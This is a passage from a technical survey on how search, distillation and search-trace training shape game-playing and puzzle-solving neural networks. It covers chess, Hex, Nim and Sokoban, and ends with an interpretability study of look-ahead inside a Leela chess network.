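More training improves the network and so reduces the need for search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of extra training replaces in Hex. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with searches of 64 nodes. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure every network's distance from it.

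Jones then took networks at various stages of training on the 9×9 board and let them play with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. Ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much during play. Players of equal strength therefore lie roughly on a line

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{play}} + 1.18\,\log_{10} C_{\text{train}} = \text{constant}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computation spent on training and $C_{\text{play}}$ the computation spent on play. On this line, cutting the cost of play by a factor of 64 takes about 34 times as much training. The exchange continues until the search has shrunk to a single node, which amounts to playing from the network alone.

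This rate surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training. Jones's suggested explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network in all of them. Training happens only once, though, so over enough games the computation saved during play makes up for the extra training. The training computation also includes the searches that produced the targets, so the exchange partly moves searching from play into training.

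Hex on a 9×9 board is an easy case. Jones's fastest network reached almost perfect play after about three hours on one graphics card, leaving a search almost nothing to improve. No network is close to that level in chess or full-size Go. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that strength grows with training computation in a similar way to Hex in Connect Four and Pentago, though these are also small games.

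Search can help during training, by producing better targets and games to learn from, or during play, by correcting the network's choice of move. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hamrick and colleagues tested these roles separately by switching MuZero's search on and off for each in control tasks, Atari games and 9×9 Go. They concluded that planning helps most during learning. Shallow searches did as well as more elaborate ones except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning. In many environments, then, a network trained with search can perform well without it. The large gaps between play with and without search come from board games, where a single reply can refute a move that looks good.

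### Stockfish as the teacher

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a teacher of a different kind. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion action values. Stockfish reports its evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, $c$, which they converted to a winning percentage:

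$$w = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes about 59%, and every forced mate counts as 100%.

They compared three training targets. A network can learn the action value of a given move, the value of a position, or simply the move that Stockfish rates best. These networks also choose their moves differently. The action-value network evaluates every legal move and picks the highest. The state-value network evaluates every position that a legal move leads to and picks the worst one for the opponent. The expert-move network runs once and picks the most probable move. The comparison used networks with 9 million parameters:

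| Target | Runs of the network per move | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | one per legal move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | one per legal move | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Expert move | one | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of action values over state values comes from the amount of data. A position with thirty legal moves supplies thirty action values but only one state value. The difference disappeared when Ruoss and colleagues gave every network the same 40 million examples.

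The expert-move network stayed about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its target contains too little information, since it includes only the best move and not how good that move is or whether another was almost as good. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

Part of the gap may have a different cause. The two value networks get about thirty runs per move, and the state-value network also uses the rules of chess to look one move ahead. Under the definitions given earlier this is a small direct optimisation, although the literature calls it searchless. Ruoss and colleagues' tests of AlphaZero and Leela show how much it can matter, because there the same network played in both ways:

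| Program | Policy, one run | Value of every legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Checking every legal move with the value output raised AlphaZero's rating by 215 points and Leela's by 126. Removing the search lowered their ratings by 693 and 566 points. The network also learns different things for its policy and value outputs, so running it once for each legal move may not fully explain the gains from checking every move.

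Ruoss and colleagues' largest network has 270 million parameters and learned action values from all 10 million games. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 2,299 in the tournament. Its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2,711. Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank as size increased. The network with 9 million parameters was rated 2,025, and the one with 136 million was rated 2,259.

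Another experiment varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant. Adding layers allows more sequential steps in a forward pass. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If a shortage of sequential steps were the main obstacle, 32 layers should have done better, unless the thinner layers or the difficulty of training a deep network cancelled the gain. The results are also rather erratic, since 4 layers did worse than 2.

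Training on more accurate Stockfish evaluations did not help the small network much either. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long for each evaluation, the network's puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. At this size, the network's capacity seems to matter more than the quality of the evaluations it learns from.

### Why one agent rates 2,895 and 2,299

The largest network also played blitz, a fast form of chess, on Lichess. Its rating was 2,895 when it played only humans and 2,299 when it played mainly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues set the scale for their tournament ratings by fixing this network's rating at 2,299, so the tournament does not independently confirm that figure.

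The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference. The first is that the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, because every forced mate counts as 100%, so it may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Humans tend to resign such positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. To limit the damage, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were clearly winning, so even these ratings partly reflect Stockfish's help.

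Another reason is that humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups are almost separate pools, and an Elo rating only has meaning relative to the players in its pool. The teacher's results support this explanation. Stockfish was rated 2,713 against programs on Lichess, below its student's 2,895 against humans, although it finished 412 points above the student in the tournament. The 596-point gap between the student's two ratings therefore doesn't measure a difference in how well it played.

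The remaining reason is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than humans do. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single blunder that the opponent refuted. Of the three explanations, this one is most directly connected to the missing search, but nobody has measured how many of the 596 points it accounts for.

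Ruoss and colleagues describe the rating against humans as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

### Chessformer

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far from a single forward pass. Its network has 191 million parameters and is rated 2,374 ± 37 when it plays the top move of its policy, or 2,466 ± 36 when it evaluates every legal move with its value output. These ratings are on the scale used by Ruoss and colleagues, whose network with 270 million parameters is rated 2,299. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues still called Chessformer the strongest searchless network.

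Chessformer learned from games that Leela played against itself in 2024, with about 600 nodes of search per move. Its policy target was the share of search visits each move received, which is a full distribution over moves of the kind Ruoss and colleagues recommended but did not test. Chessformer plays better with one run of its network than their model does with thirty. This is consistent with their explanation, but the teacher and the network design also differed.

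How much of a search a network can absorb depends partly on how well its structure suits the game. Chessformer represents each of the 64 squares separately and computes, from the whole position, how strongly each square should attend to every other. This lets it adapt to the way pieces move and to whether lines are open or blocked. In a controlled comparison between small networks, this method scored 83 Elo points higher than a standard encoding of the squares. An older convolutional Leela network of almost the same size was rated 2,096 when playing from its policy alone, 278 points below Chessformer. Chessformer also needs about a fiftieth as much computation per move as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network.

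The difference between the two Leela networks is smaller with search. Monroe and colleagues put each network into the full engine and found that Chessformer added a little over 100 points. The figures come from different tournaments, and strong engines draw many of their games, which compresses ratings. Still, one would expect a smaller gap if the search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

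Chessformer's policy is still rated about 480 points below the 2,858 that Leela reached with 400 simulations in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The comparison is only approximate because the two ratings come from different tournaments and different networks.

### Accuracy by depth of mate

Forced mates show more precisely where the loss occurs, because their depth is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Chessformer network on 20,000 positions for each mate depth from one to four moves and on 4,465 mates in five. The network had to choose a correct move at every step of the solution, using one forward pass per move.

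| Mate in | Solved | Implied success at the first move | Probability of sampling the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.915 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.819 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 0.615 |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% | 0.344 |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% | 0.161 |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, so its success rate would fall somewhat even if every move were equally easy. The third column roughly corrects for this. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If those positions are about as hard as the ones in the mate-in-four test, the success rates imply that the network found the first move in $58.0/77.2$, or 75%, of cases. On that assumption, the first move itself becomes much harder to find as the mate gets longer, with the error rate rising from below 0.1% for a mate in one to about 25% for a mate in five.

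The last column, a stricter measure, gives the probability that the network would produce the whole solution if it sampled each move from its policy, averaged geometrically over the positions. A network can rank the right move first while giving it only modest probability, and this happens more often in long mates.

A network that misses a forced mate may still win more slowly with the move it plays instead. This is one reason it can miss 42% of mates in five and still play whole games at a high level.

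### Training beyond imitation

Miłosz and colleagues argue against imitation partly because the visit shares and the training positions both come from players that search, the two mismatches described earlier. They also cite interpretability research on a smaller Leela network, in which late layers often override a winning move that earlier layers had favoured.

In their self-play training without search, the network learns from one move at a time. After a move $a$ leads from position $s$ to position $s'$, the program calculates

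$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s)$$

where $v$ is the expected score for the player to move, between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. The subtraction from 1 is needed because the opponent moves next. If the position after the move looks better than the position before it did, $A$ is positive and training raises the probability of that move.

Without restraint, this kind of training quickly concentrates all probability on a few moves, and the network stops trying the others. Miłosz and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}},\pi)$, which keeps the new policy $\pi$ from abandoning moves to which the original network gave high probability. Grill and colleagues' description of tree search has the same penalty, with the prior in place of the original network, so the solution for a single position has the same form.

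Suppose that the original network gives two moves probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and that their expected scores without search are 0.50 and 0.52. With $\beta=0.01$, the value Miłosz and colleagues used in most runs, the best policy gives the second move a probability of 0.79, so a difference of two percentage points in expected score is enough to change which move is more likely. In a real run, the estimates are noisy and training stops long before it reaches this solution.

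The randomness of play also depends on the position. The network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the entropy of this prediction measures how uncertain the result is. The program samples moves almost exactly from the policy when the result is uncertain, and plays the top move when the game is practically decided, to avoid wasting training time on random mistakes in won positions.

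The 2,000 training steps used 1,024 positions each, or about two million in all. The table gives the main results, with the original network as the baseline:

| Training | Puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.9% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | +10 |
| Self-play, bonus for spreading probability over all moves | 94.9% | −6 |
| Self-play, penalty for abandoning the original moves | 94.9% | +12 |
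| The same penalty, ordinary sampling throughout | 94.7% | +17 |
| Supervised training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | −258 |

The Elo changes are uncertain by about 8 points. The largest gain from the many settings tried was 16.6 points, so luck probably contributed to it, as Miłosz and colleagues acknowledge. In 1,000 direct games against the original network, the version with that gain won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. A different run had the best puzzle result among those with the penalty.

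Most of the puzzles that the improved networks newly solved were ones the original network had nearly got right. Miłosz and colleagues grouped all the positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move by the probability it gave the right one. Training corrected about 41% of the errors where this probability was above 0.3, about 4% where it was between 0.05 and 0.15, and none of the 390 where it was below 0.05. A network can only learn from moves that it sometimes plays, so the method depends on how widely training on visit shares had spread the policy's probability across moves. There is no sign in these results that a short run can recover a move the original network had almost ruled out, though a longer run might recover such moves.

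### Solving puzzles and winning games

The last row of the table comes from a control experiment. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles. It improved more on the test puzzles than any self-play version did, and its accuracy on the hardest ones rose from 60% to 68%. But in whole games it lost about 258 Elo points and scored only 22% against the network it started from.

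They attribute this to the choice of training positions. Every puzzle contains a decisive move, while many positions in a game call for a quiet move that improves a piece or prevents a threat. A network trained only on puzzles may therefore learn to play forcing moves in positions that call for quiet ones. Whatever the cause, the skill gained from puzzles did not carry over to the positions that arise in the network's own games.

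The gap between puzzle solving and game results was even wider in another of their runs, which used a very large bonus for spreading probability over all moves. The network still solved 83% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Similar mismatches occur between systems. In Monroe and colleagues' tests, Chessformer's policy solved slightly fewer puzzles than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, 93.5% against 94.2%, but its rating was 75 points higher. Puzzle positions are also known to contain a strong move, whereas in a game a single blunder can undo forty good moves.

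In an earlier experiment, a network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first day of training. Matching good answers, whether from puzzles or experts, is therefore weak evidence of playing strength.

### Nim

The AlphaZero loop works well in all the games discussed so far, and only the size of the remaining gap is in doubt. *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reports that the loop itself performs poorly on Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

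Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy for Nim since 1901. A player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

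Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style training learned Nim on small boards but learned much more slowly as the board grew. They attribute this to how little information part of a Nim position gives about who is winning. A chess player can usually tell who is ahead even with a corner of the board covered, but when one Nim heap is covered, the other heaps give almost no indication. For example, if the visible heaps have 4 and 5 counters, the player to move loses if the hidden heap has exactly one counter and wins otherwise.

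The value estimates of a network that has learned only part of the rule are therefore close to guesses. A search that relies on them can improve on the network's prior mainly where its simulations reach the end of the game, which happens often with a few small heaps and rarely with many large ones. The training loop depends on the search being stronger than the network at the start, and in large games of Nim it is hardly stronger.

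Training fails to find the rule for perfect play in Nim, even though a network could represent it. Constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can check whether a number of 1s is even, so the limits on fixed-depth networks described earlier don't exclude a perfect Nim player. The success of searchless play in chess and Go must then depend partly on the fact that, in those games, a rough impression of a position is already useful and can improve gradually.

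### What strength can't reveal about the computation

A rating or puzzle score depends only on the moves a system plays, and very different computations can produce equally good moves. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6% of the puzzles, and their transformer solved 95.4% by evaluating each legal move once. AlphaZero builds a tree of future positions in ordinary program code, but one cannot tell from the scores whether the transformer does anything similar inside its network. The systems along each of Jones's lines of equal strength also differ in their computation, with more search at one end and more training at the other.

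Ruoss and colleagues point out that their network can't have memorised its answers, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. They conclude that the transformer contains an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The evidence rules out a simple lookup table and shows that the network approximates the results of Stockfish's search in new positions. But a network could do that by recognising patterns of pieces that tend to go with high evaluations, without representing any future moves.

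The decline with mate depth is similarly ambiguous. A network that looks a few moves ahead and then runs out of layers would do well on short mates and badly on long ones. So would a network that relies on patterns, because long mates are more varied and each type appears less often in training. To separate these explanations using behaviour alone, researchers would need to test the network on short mates with unfamiliar patterns and long mates with familiar ones.

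Failures are no easier to interpret. If late layers can override a winning move that earlier layers favoured, the network may have found the right move even when its final answer is wrong.

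## Training experiments: learning the steps of a search instead of its result

A network trained only on a search's final answers has to learn its own way of producing them. Researchers can instead train it on a written record of the search, called a *trace*, which includes the dead ends and the points where the search went back to try something else. Most of the models in these experiments write *tokens* (words, numbers or symbols) one at a time, each depending on those before it. A model trained on traces can therefore carry out a search in its own output.

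Suppose that the task is to make 16 from the numbers 2, 5 and 6:

| Search trace | Answer only |
|---|---|
| 5 + 6 = 11, leaving 2 and 11 | 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 6 and 10 |
| 11 + 2 = 13, not 16 | 10 + 6 = 16, target reached |
| 11 − 2 = 9, not 16 | |
| 11 × 2 = 22, not 16 | |
| Back to 2, 5 and 6 | |
| 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 6 and 10 | |
| 10 + 6 = 16, target reached | |

Ordinary distillation would keep only the right-hand column, or just its first line if it used a target like AlphaZero's policy target. The left-hand column also shows that starting with 5 + 6 fails, and why.

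Writing out the search also lets a model perform more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so a 16-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run through up to 16,000 layers in sequence, if the tokens carry the intermediate results.

An older approach built the steps of the search into the network. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) kept the control flow of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) but replaced its hand-written rules with small networks. These networks choose which branch to follow, evaluate new states and pass the results back to the root as lists of numbers. In small searches on Sokoban, the learned version clearly beat ordinary MCTS. Training on traces needs no special design because the search is written out as text for the model to predict.

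### Searchformer

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on traces of $A^*$, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, as it solved mazes and Sokoban puzzles. $A^*$ keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet examined. For each state $n$, it stores the cost $c(n)$ of getting there and an estimate $h(n)$ of the remaining cost, and it always examines the state with the lowest $c(n)+h(n)$ next. In the mazes, $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. In Sokoban, it is the sum of the distances from each box to the nearest dock.

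The trace gets a new line whenever $A^*$ adds a state to the list or examines one. In a 3×3 maze, the line "create 0 1 c1 c2" records that the search has reached the square (0, 1), one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A later line, "close 0 1 c1 c2", records that the search has examined this square. The shortest path follows the trace as a separate plan. For comparison, Lehnert and colleagues trained other models to write only the plan, which made the sequences ten to a hundred times shorter.

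In the mazes, traces helped most when data were scarce. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the answer-only models did much worse, and even the smallest trace-trained model beat far larger ones that had learned only from answers. In Sokoban the differences were smaller:

| Training | Parameters | Solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
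| Traces | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Traces, after three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Answers only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Traces | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Answers only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Traces mainly improved plan quality and the results of small models. The largest answer-only model solved the most puzzles. The test set had 200 puzzles, so the gap between 93.7% and 92.2% in the last column is three puzzles.

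The rounds of shortening changed how the model searched. In each round, the model wrote 32 traces for every training puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original. They then trained the model on the new collection. After three rounds, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of $A^*$ on the puzzles it solved optimally. Lehnert and colleagues call the resulting model Searchformer and conclude that it no longer imitates $A^*$. Searchformer is not a faster solver, since each of its search steps takes several forward passes of a large network, and a simple program can already solve these puzzles. The result matters because the model improved a search it had learned by imitation.

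### Stream of Search

Searchformer learned from an algorithm that reliably finds the shortest path. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, also included failed searches in the training data. Their task was Countdown, a game like the puzzle above but with four numbers and a target between 10 and 100. They wrote 12 search programs. Some follow one line to its end before going back, while others examine several options at each level before going deeper. The programs produced 500,000 traces, of which 57% reached the target.

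In one of the puzzles, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The recorded search generates 30 intermediate states before it reaches the solution 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The answer-only version has just three steps, which happen to be different: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

After the same number of training steps, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of new problems and the model trained on answers solved 25.73%, even though the answer-only model had seen a correct solution to every training problem. But a model that searches can try dozens of combinations before it reaches the target, while the other model gets one attempt. The maze experiments suggest that extra attempts don't fully explain the gap. Lehnert and colleagues let both kinds of model write 64 sequences per maze and counted a maze as solved if any sequence contained an optimal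 plan, and the trace-trained models still did better.

The model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from. Those programs had exact arithmetic, while the model did its own and made about two mistakes per trace. It also did not copy any single program. Its overlap with the programs ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means visiting exactly the same states.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further in two ways. In the Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR), the model writes traces for the training problems and learns from those that reach the target, much like expert iteration without a separate expert. The other method, a form of reinforcement learning called Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), rewarded traces for being correct and short. Each method raised accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample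 of training problems whose recorded search had failed, though another of the 12 programs might have solved many of these. They solved about 4% of the problems that none of the programs could solve.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) uses failed searches more directly. When a model's search has reached one step of a known solution but missed the next, the method inserts the missing step, cuts off the rest of the trace and has the model continue from there. The model then learns from traces in which its own mistakes are followed by the right step.

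It remains unclear whether models need to train on search traces at all. Plain reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers and leaves it to find its own method. STaR and APA both started from a model that already wrote searches, so their gains don't show what rewards alone would have achieved, and Lehnert and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. In chess, Miłosz and colleagues improved a distilled network slightly by self-play, but that network chooses its move in one forward pass and writes no trace. A fair test would train the same model with the same amount of computation, once with traces to copy and once without.

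### Searching larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result on a simpler task. Small transformers were given a graph (a set of points with one-way connections between them), a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers could generate unlimited training data, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure.

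How well a model learned to search depended heavily on the graphs it was trained on. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these did badly on longer searches. When Saparov and colleagues made short and long searches equally common, a six-layer model learned to search graphs of up to 41 points almost perfectly. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

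The researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not reliably need less training.

Training the model to write out the search helped only partly. When the model had to continue a depth-first trace one point at a time, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, probably because each step needs little computation. But learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute for each one, so they saved no compute overall.

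This is compatible with Searchformer's success. In a maze, a square's coordinates determine its neighbours. In these graphs the connections are arbitrary, and the model has to look them up in a shuffled list. The models were also tiny, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones, or training that begins with easy graphs, might do better. Their results are evidence that a correct search can be hard to learn even with perfect data, and that traces don't remove this difficulty.

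### Internal and external planning in board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested a search run outside the model and a search that the model writes out itself. Their transformer has 2.7 billion parameters and learned only from text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a chess position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can write out the position that follows a move.

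In external planning, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls the model for every new position. The model also supplies the rules of chess. The model's rating rose from 2,923 without search to 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000, although the longest searches took about 12 minutes per move. These ratings use a different scale from those in the previous section. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer gets 2,926 on this scale.

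For internal planning, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on written search trees with evaluations from Stockfish. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each position and how far ahead to look. The model then writes the tree branch by branch, evaluates the positions, carries the values back to the root assuming each side picks its best move, and outputs a move. In one example, a move to d6 ranks highest in the first evaluation, but after looking one move further the model switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

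The written trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and the model played better when it wrote larger ones. The largest trees tested had four moves at each point and a depth of two, much shallower than the external search. The tests also ended each game once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model had not learned to finish won positions efficiently. Still, a model that writes down several moves, evaluates each and picks the best optimises directly in its output, as long as its choice depends on what it wrote.

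### Drafting one line of play by diffusion

A line of moves that a model writes out can influence its choice of move only if the line comes first or the model can go back and revise the move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a chess model, DiffuSearch, that can revise. It starts with a row of blanks for the next move, the resulting position, the reply and so on, up to four moves. It fills in the blanks over 20 rounds, each time keeping the entries it is most confident about and redoing the rest. Every entry can affect every other, so a later move in the draft can change the first one. The model was trained on lines in which both sides play the moves Stockfish rates highest.

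After training on 100,000 games, DiffuSearch had a rating of 1,995 and solved 58.5% of the test puzzles. A transformer trained on the same games to predict only the next move had a rating of 1,467 and solved 20.8%. Adding MCTS with 100 simulations to that transformer raised its rating by just two points, to 1,469.

The explicit search that Ye and colleagues report beating hardly worked. They suggest that errors in its value network accumulated. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, where the value network was much better, search made AlphaZero far stronger. Ye and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a diffusion model can replace a good search.

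A further experiment varied what the model had to predict and measured how often it found Stockfish's move. These models learned from 10,000 games:

| Prediction target | Stockfish's move found |
|---|---|
| Next move only | 22.1% |
| Next move and later best moves, without positions | 15.1% |
| Next move, then random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| Next move, then random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
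| Next move, then best moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Most of the improvement remained when the later moves were random, as long as the positions were the ones those moves produced. The model seems to have gained mainly from learning how moves change the board, and only a little from learning good continuations. Its drafts were also unreliable. By the third move after the first, only about half of the predicted moves were legal, although more training data made the predicted positions much more accurate.

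Ye and colleagues call the method implicit search. It is at most look-ahead by the definitions given earlier, because the model drafts a single line and its training examples contain no rejected alternatives.

### What a trace keeps, and what may still decide the answer

A search trace records much of what visit shares leave out, such as the refutation of a bad capture, so a model trained on it could learn why the capture fails. People can also read the trace to check whether the search included a particular move.

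A model that writes out a search does not necessarily choose its answer by that search. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left the values of states and the reasons for discarding branches out of their traces, so the model has to judge which branch to follow next inside its forward passes. If it does this well enough, that judgement could account for most of its success.

The model might also have computed the answer before it starts writing. Lehnert and colleagues' largest answer-only model solved 96.5% of the Sokoban puzzles without a trace. A trace-trained model could have a similar ability and write the trace as well, because training rewards it for predicting both parts correctly but doesn't require the plan to depend on the trace. The rounds of shortening didn't require this either, since they selected traces only for their length and the plan at the end.

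Saparov and colleagues examined the activations of the models that had learned to output the next point directly. For every point in the graph at once, these models compute the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. A depth-first trace of the same graph, by contrast, visits one point at a time and backs out of dead ends. If a model that writes such traces also had the parallel mechanism, it could compute which branch leads to the goal while still writing out the others.

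Some tasks allow the answer to be more independent of the trace than others. In Countdown, the solution consists of lines in the trace, so changing those lines changes the solution. In a maze, the plan is separate text that follows the trace, and the model could in principle write it from the maze alone. Researchers can test whether the plan depends on the trace by editing the trace before the model writes the plan, for instance by marking an open route as blocked, and checking whether the plan changes.

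## Interpretability: look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela's network produces no trace that people could read or edit, so finding out whether it looks ahead requires examining its activations. Jenner and colleagues examined those of a version with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. This transformer stores a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. A move's score depends on only two of the final lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square where it lands, called the *target square*.

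Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers work in a similar way. If the network represents a future move, it probably does so in the activations of that move's squares. This meant they had few places to test.

### Selecting and altering the puzzles

Each player's turn counts as a separate move here, so the first move of a puzzle is the solution, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network plays the knight move because of the mate, changing its representation of h4 should make the knight move less likely.

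The researchers expected to find look-ahead mainly in positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so they filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10% and the full network gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one clear line. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

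For the patching, a program generated a few hundred altered versions of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept the versions that cut the full network's probability for the solution to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it. From these, it chose the version that changed the weak network's output least. The chosen alteration therefore matters for a reason that the weak network does not detect.

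### The third move's target square

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the fall in the log odds of the solution,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives it.

In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the first move's target square did, because the network reads the move's score from it. In between, the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

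If these activations do represent the third move, the network has learned to compute part of the line of play that its training target did not include.

### How the information travels

The network passes information between squares through *attention heads*, with 24 in each layer. Each head calculates a 64×64 table of weights that set how much each square receives from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest.

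In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the solution by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, which would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's position also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square loses importance at about layer 12, just as the first move's square gains it. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight had less effect, so the information must often take other routes or matter less.

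A square such as h4 might be important because a rook can already go there, whatever happens afterwards. To test this, Jenner and colleagues used heads whose weights follow the movement of one type of piece. They found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece arriving there. They kept the link to the square the piece comes from, so the network could still represent the move itself, but not what the piece would do from its new square.

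This cut lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. The same cut in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. The result is the study's most direct evidence that the consequences of a future move influence the present one, though these heads probably also have simpler uses.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that a square matters, but not what its activations represent. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the third move's target square $t_3$ from the first move's target square $t_1$. It scores each square $y$ by comparing its activations with those of $t_1$:

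$$\Pr(t_3=y \mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\,h_{t_1}+c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of numbers for square $y$ after a given layer, and the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The formula is modelled on the way an attention head calculates its weights. Using the output of layer 12, the probe found the right square in 92% of the puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%.

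The 92% figure applies to puzzles that the network solves and that have a single clear line. It would have to be lower where the opponent has several reasonable replies, because the third move then depends on which reply the opponent picks.

### Solved puzzles and sacrifices

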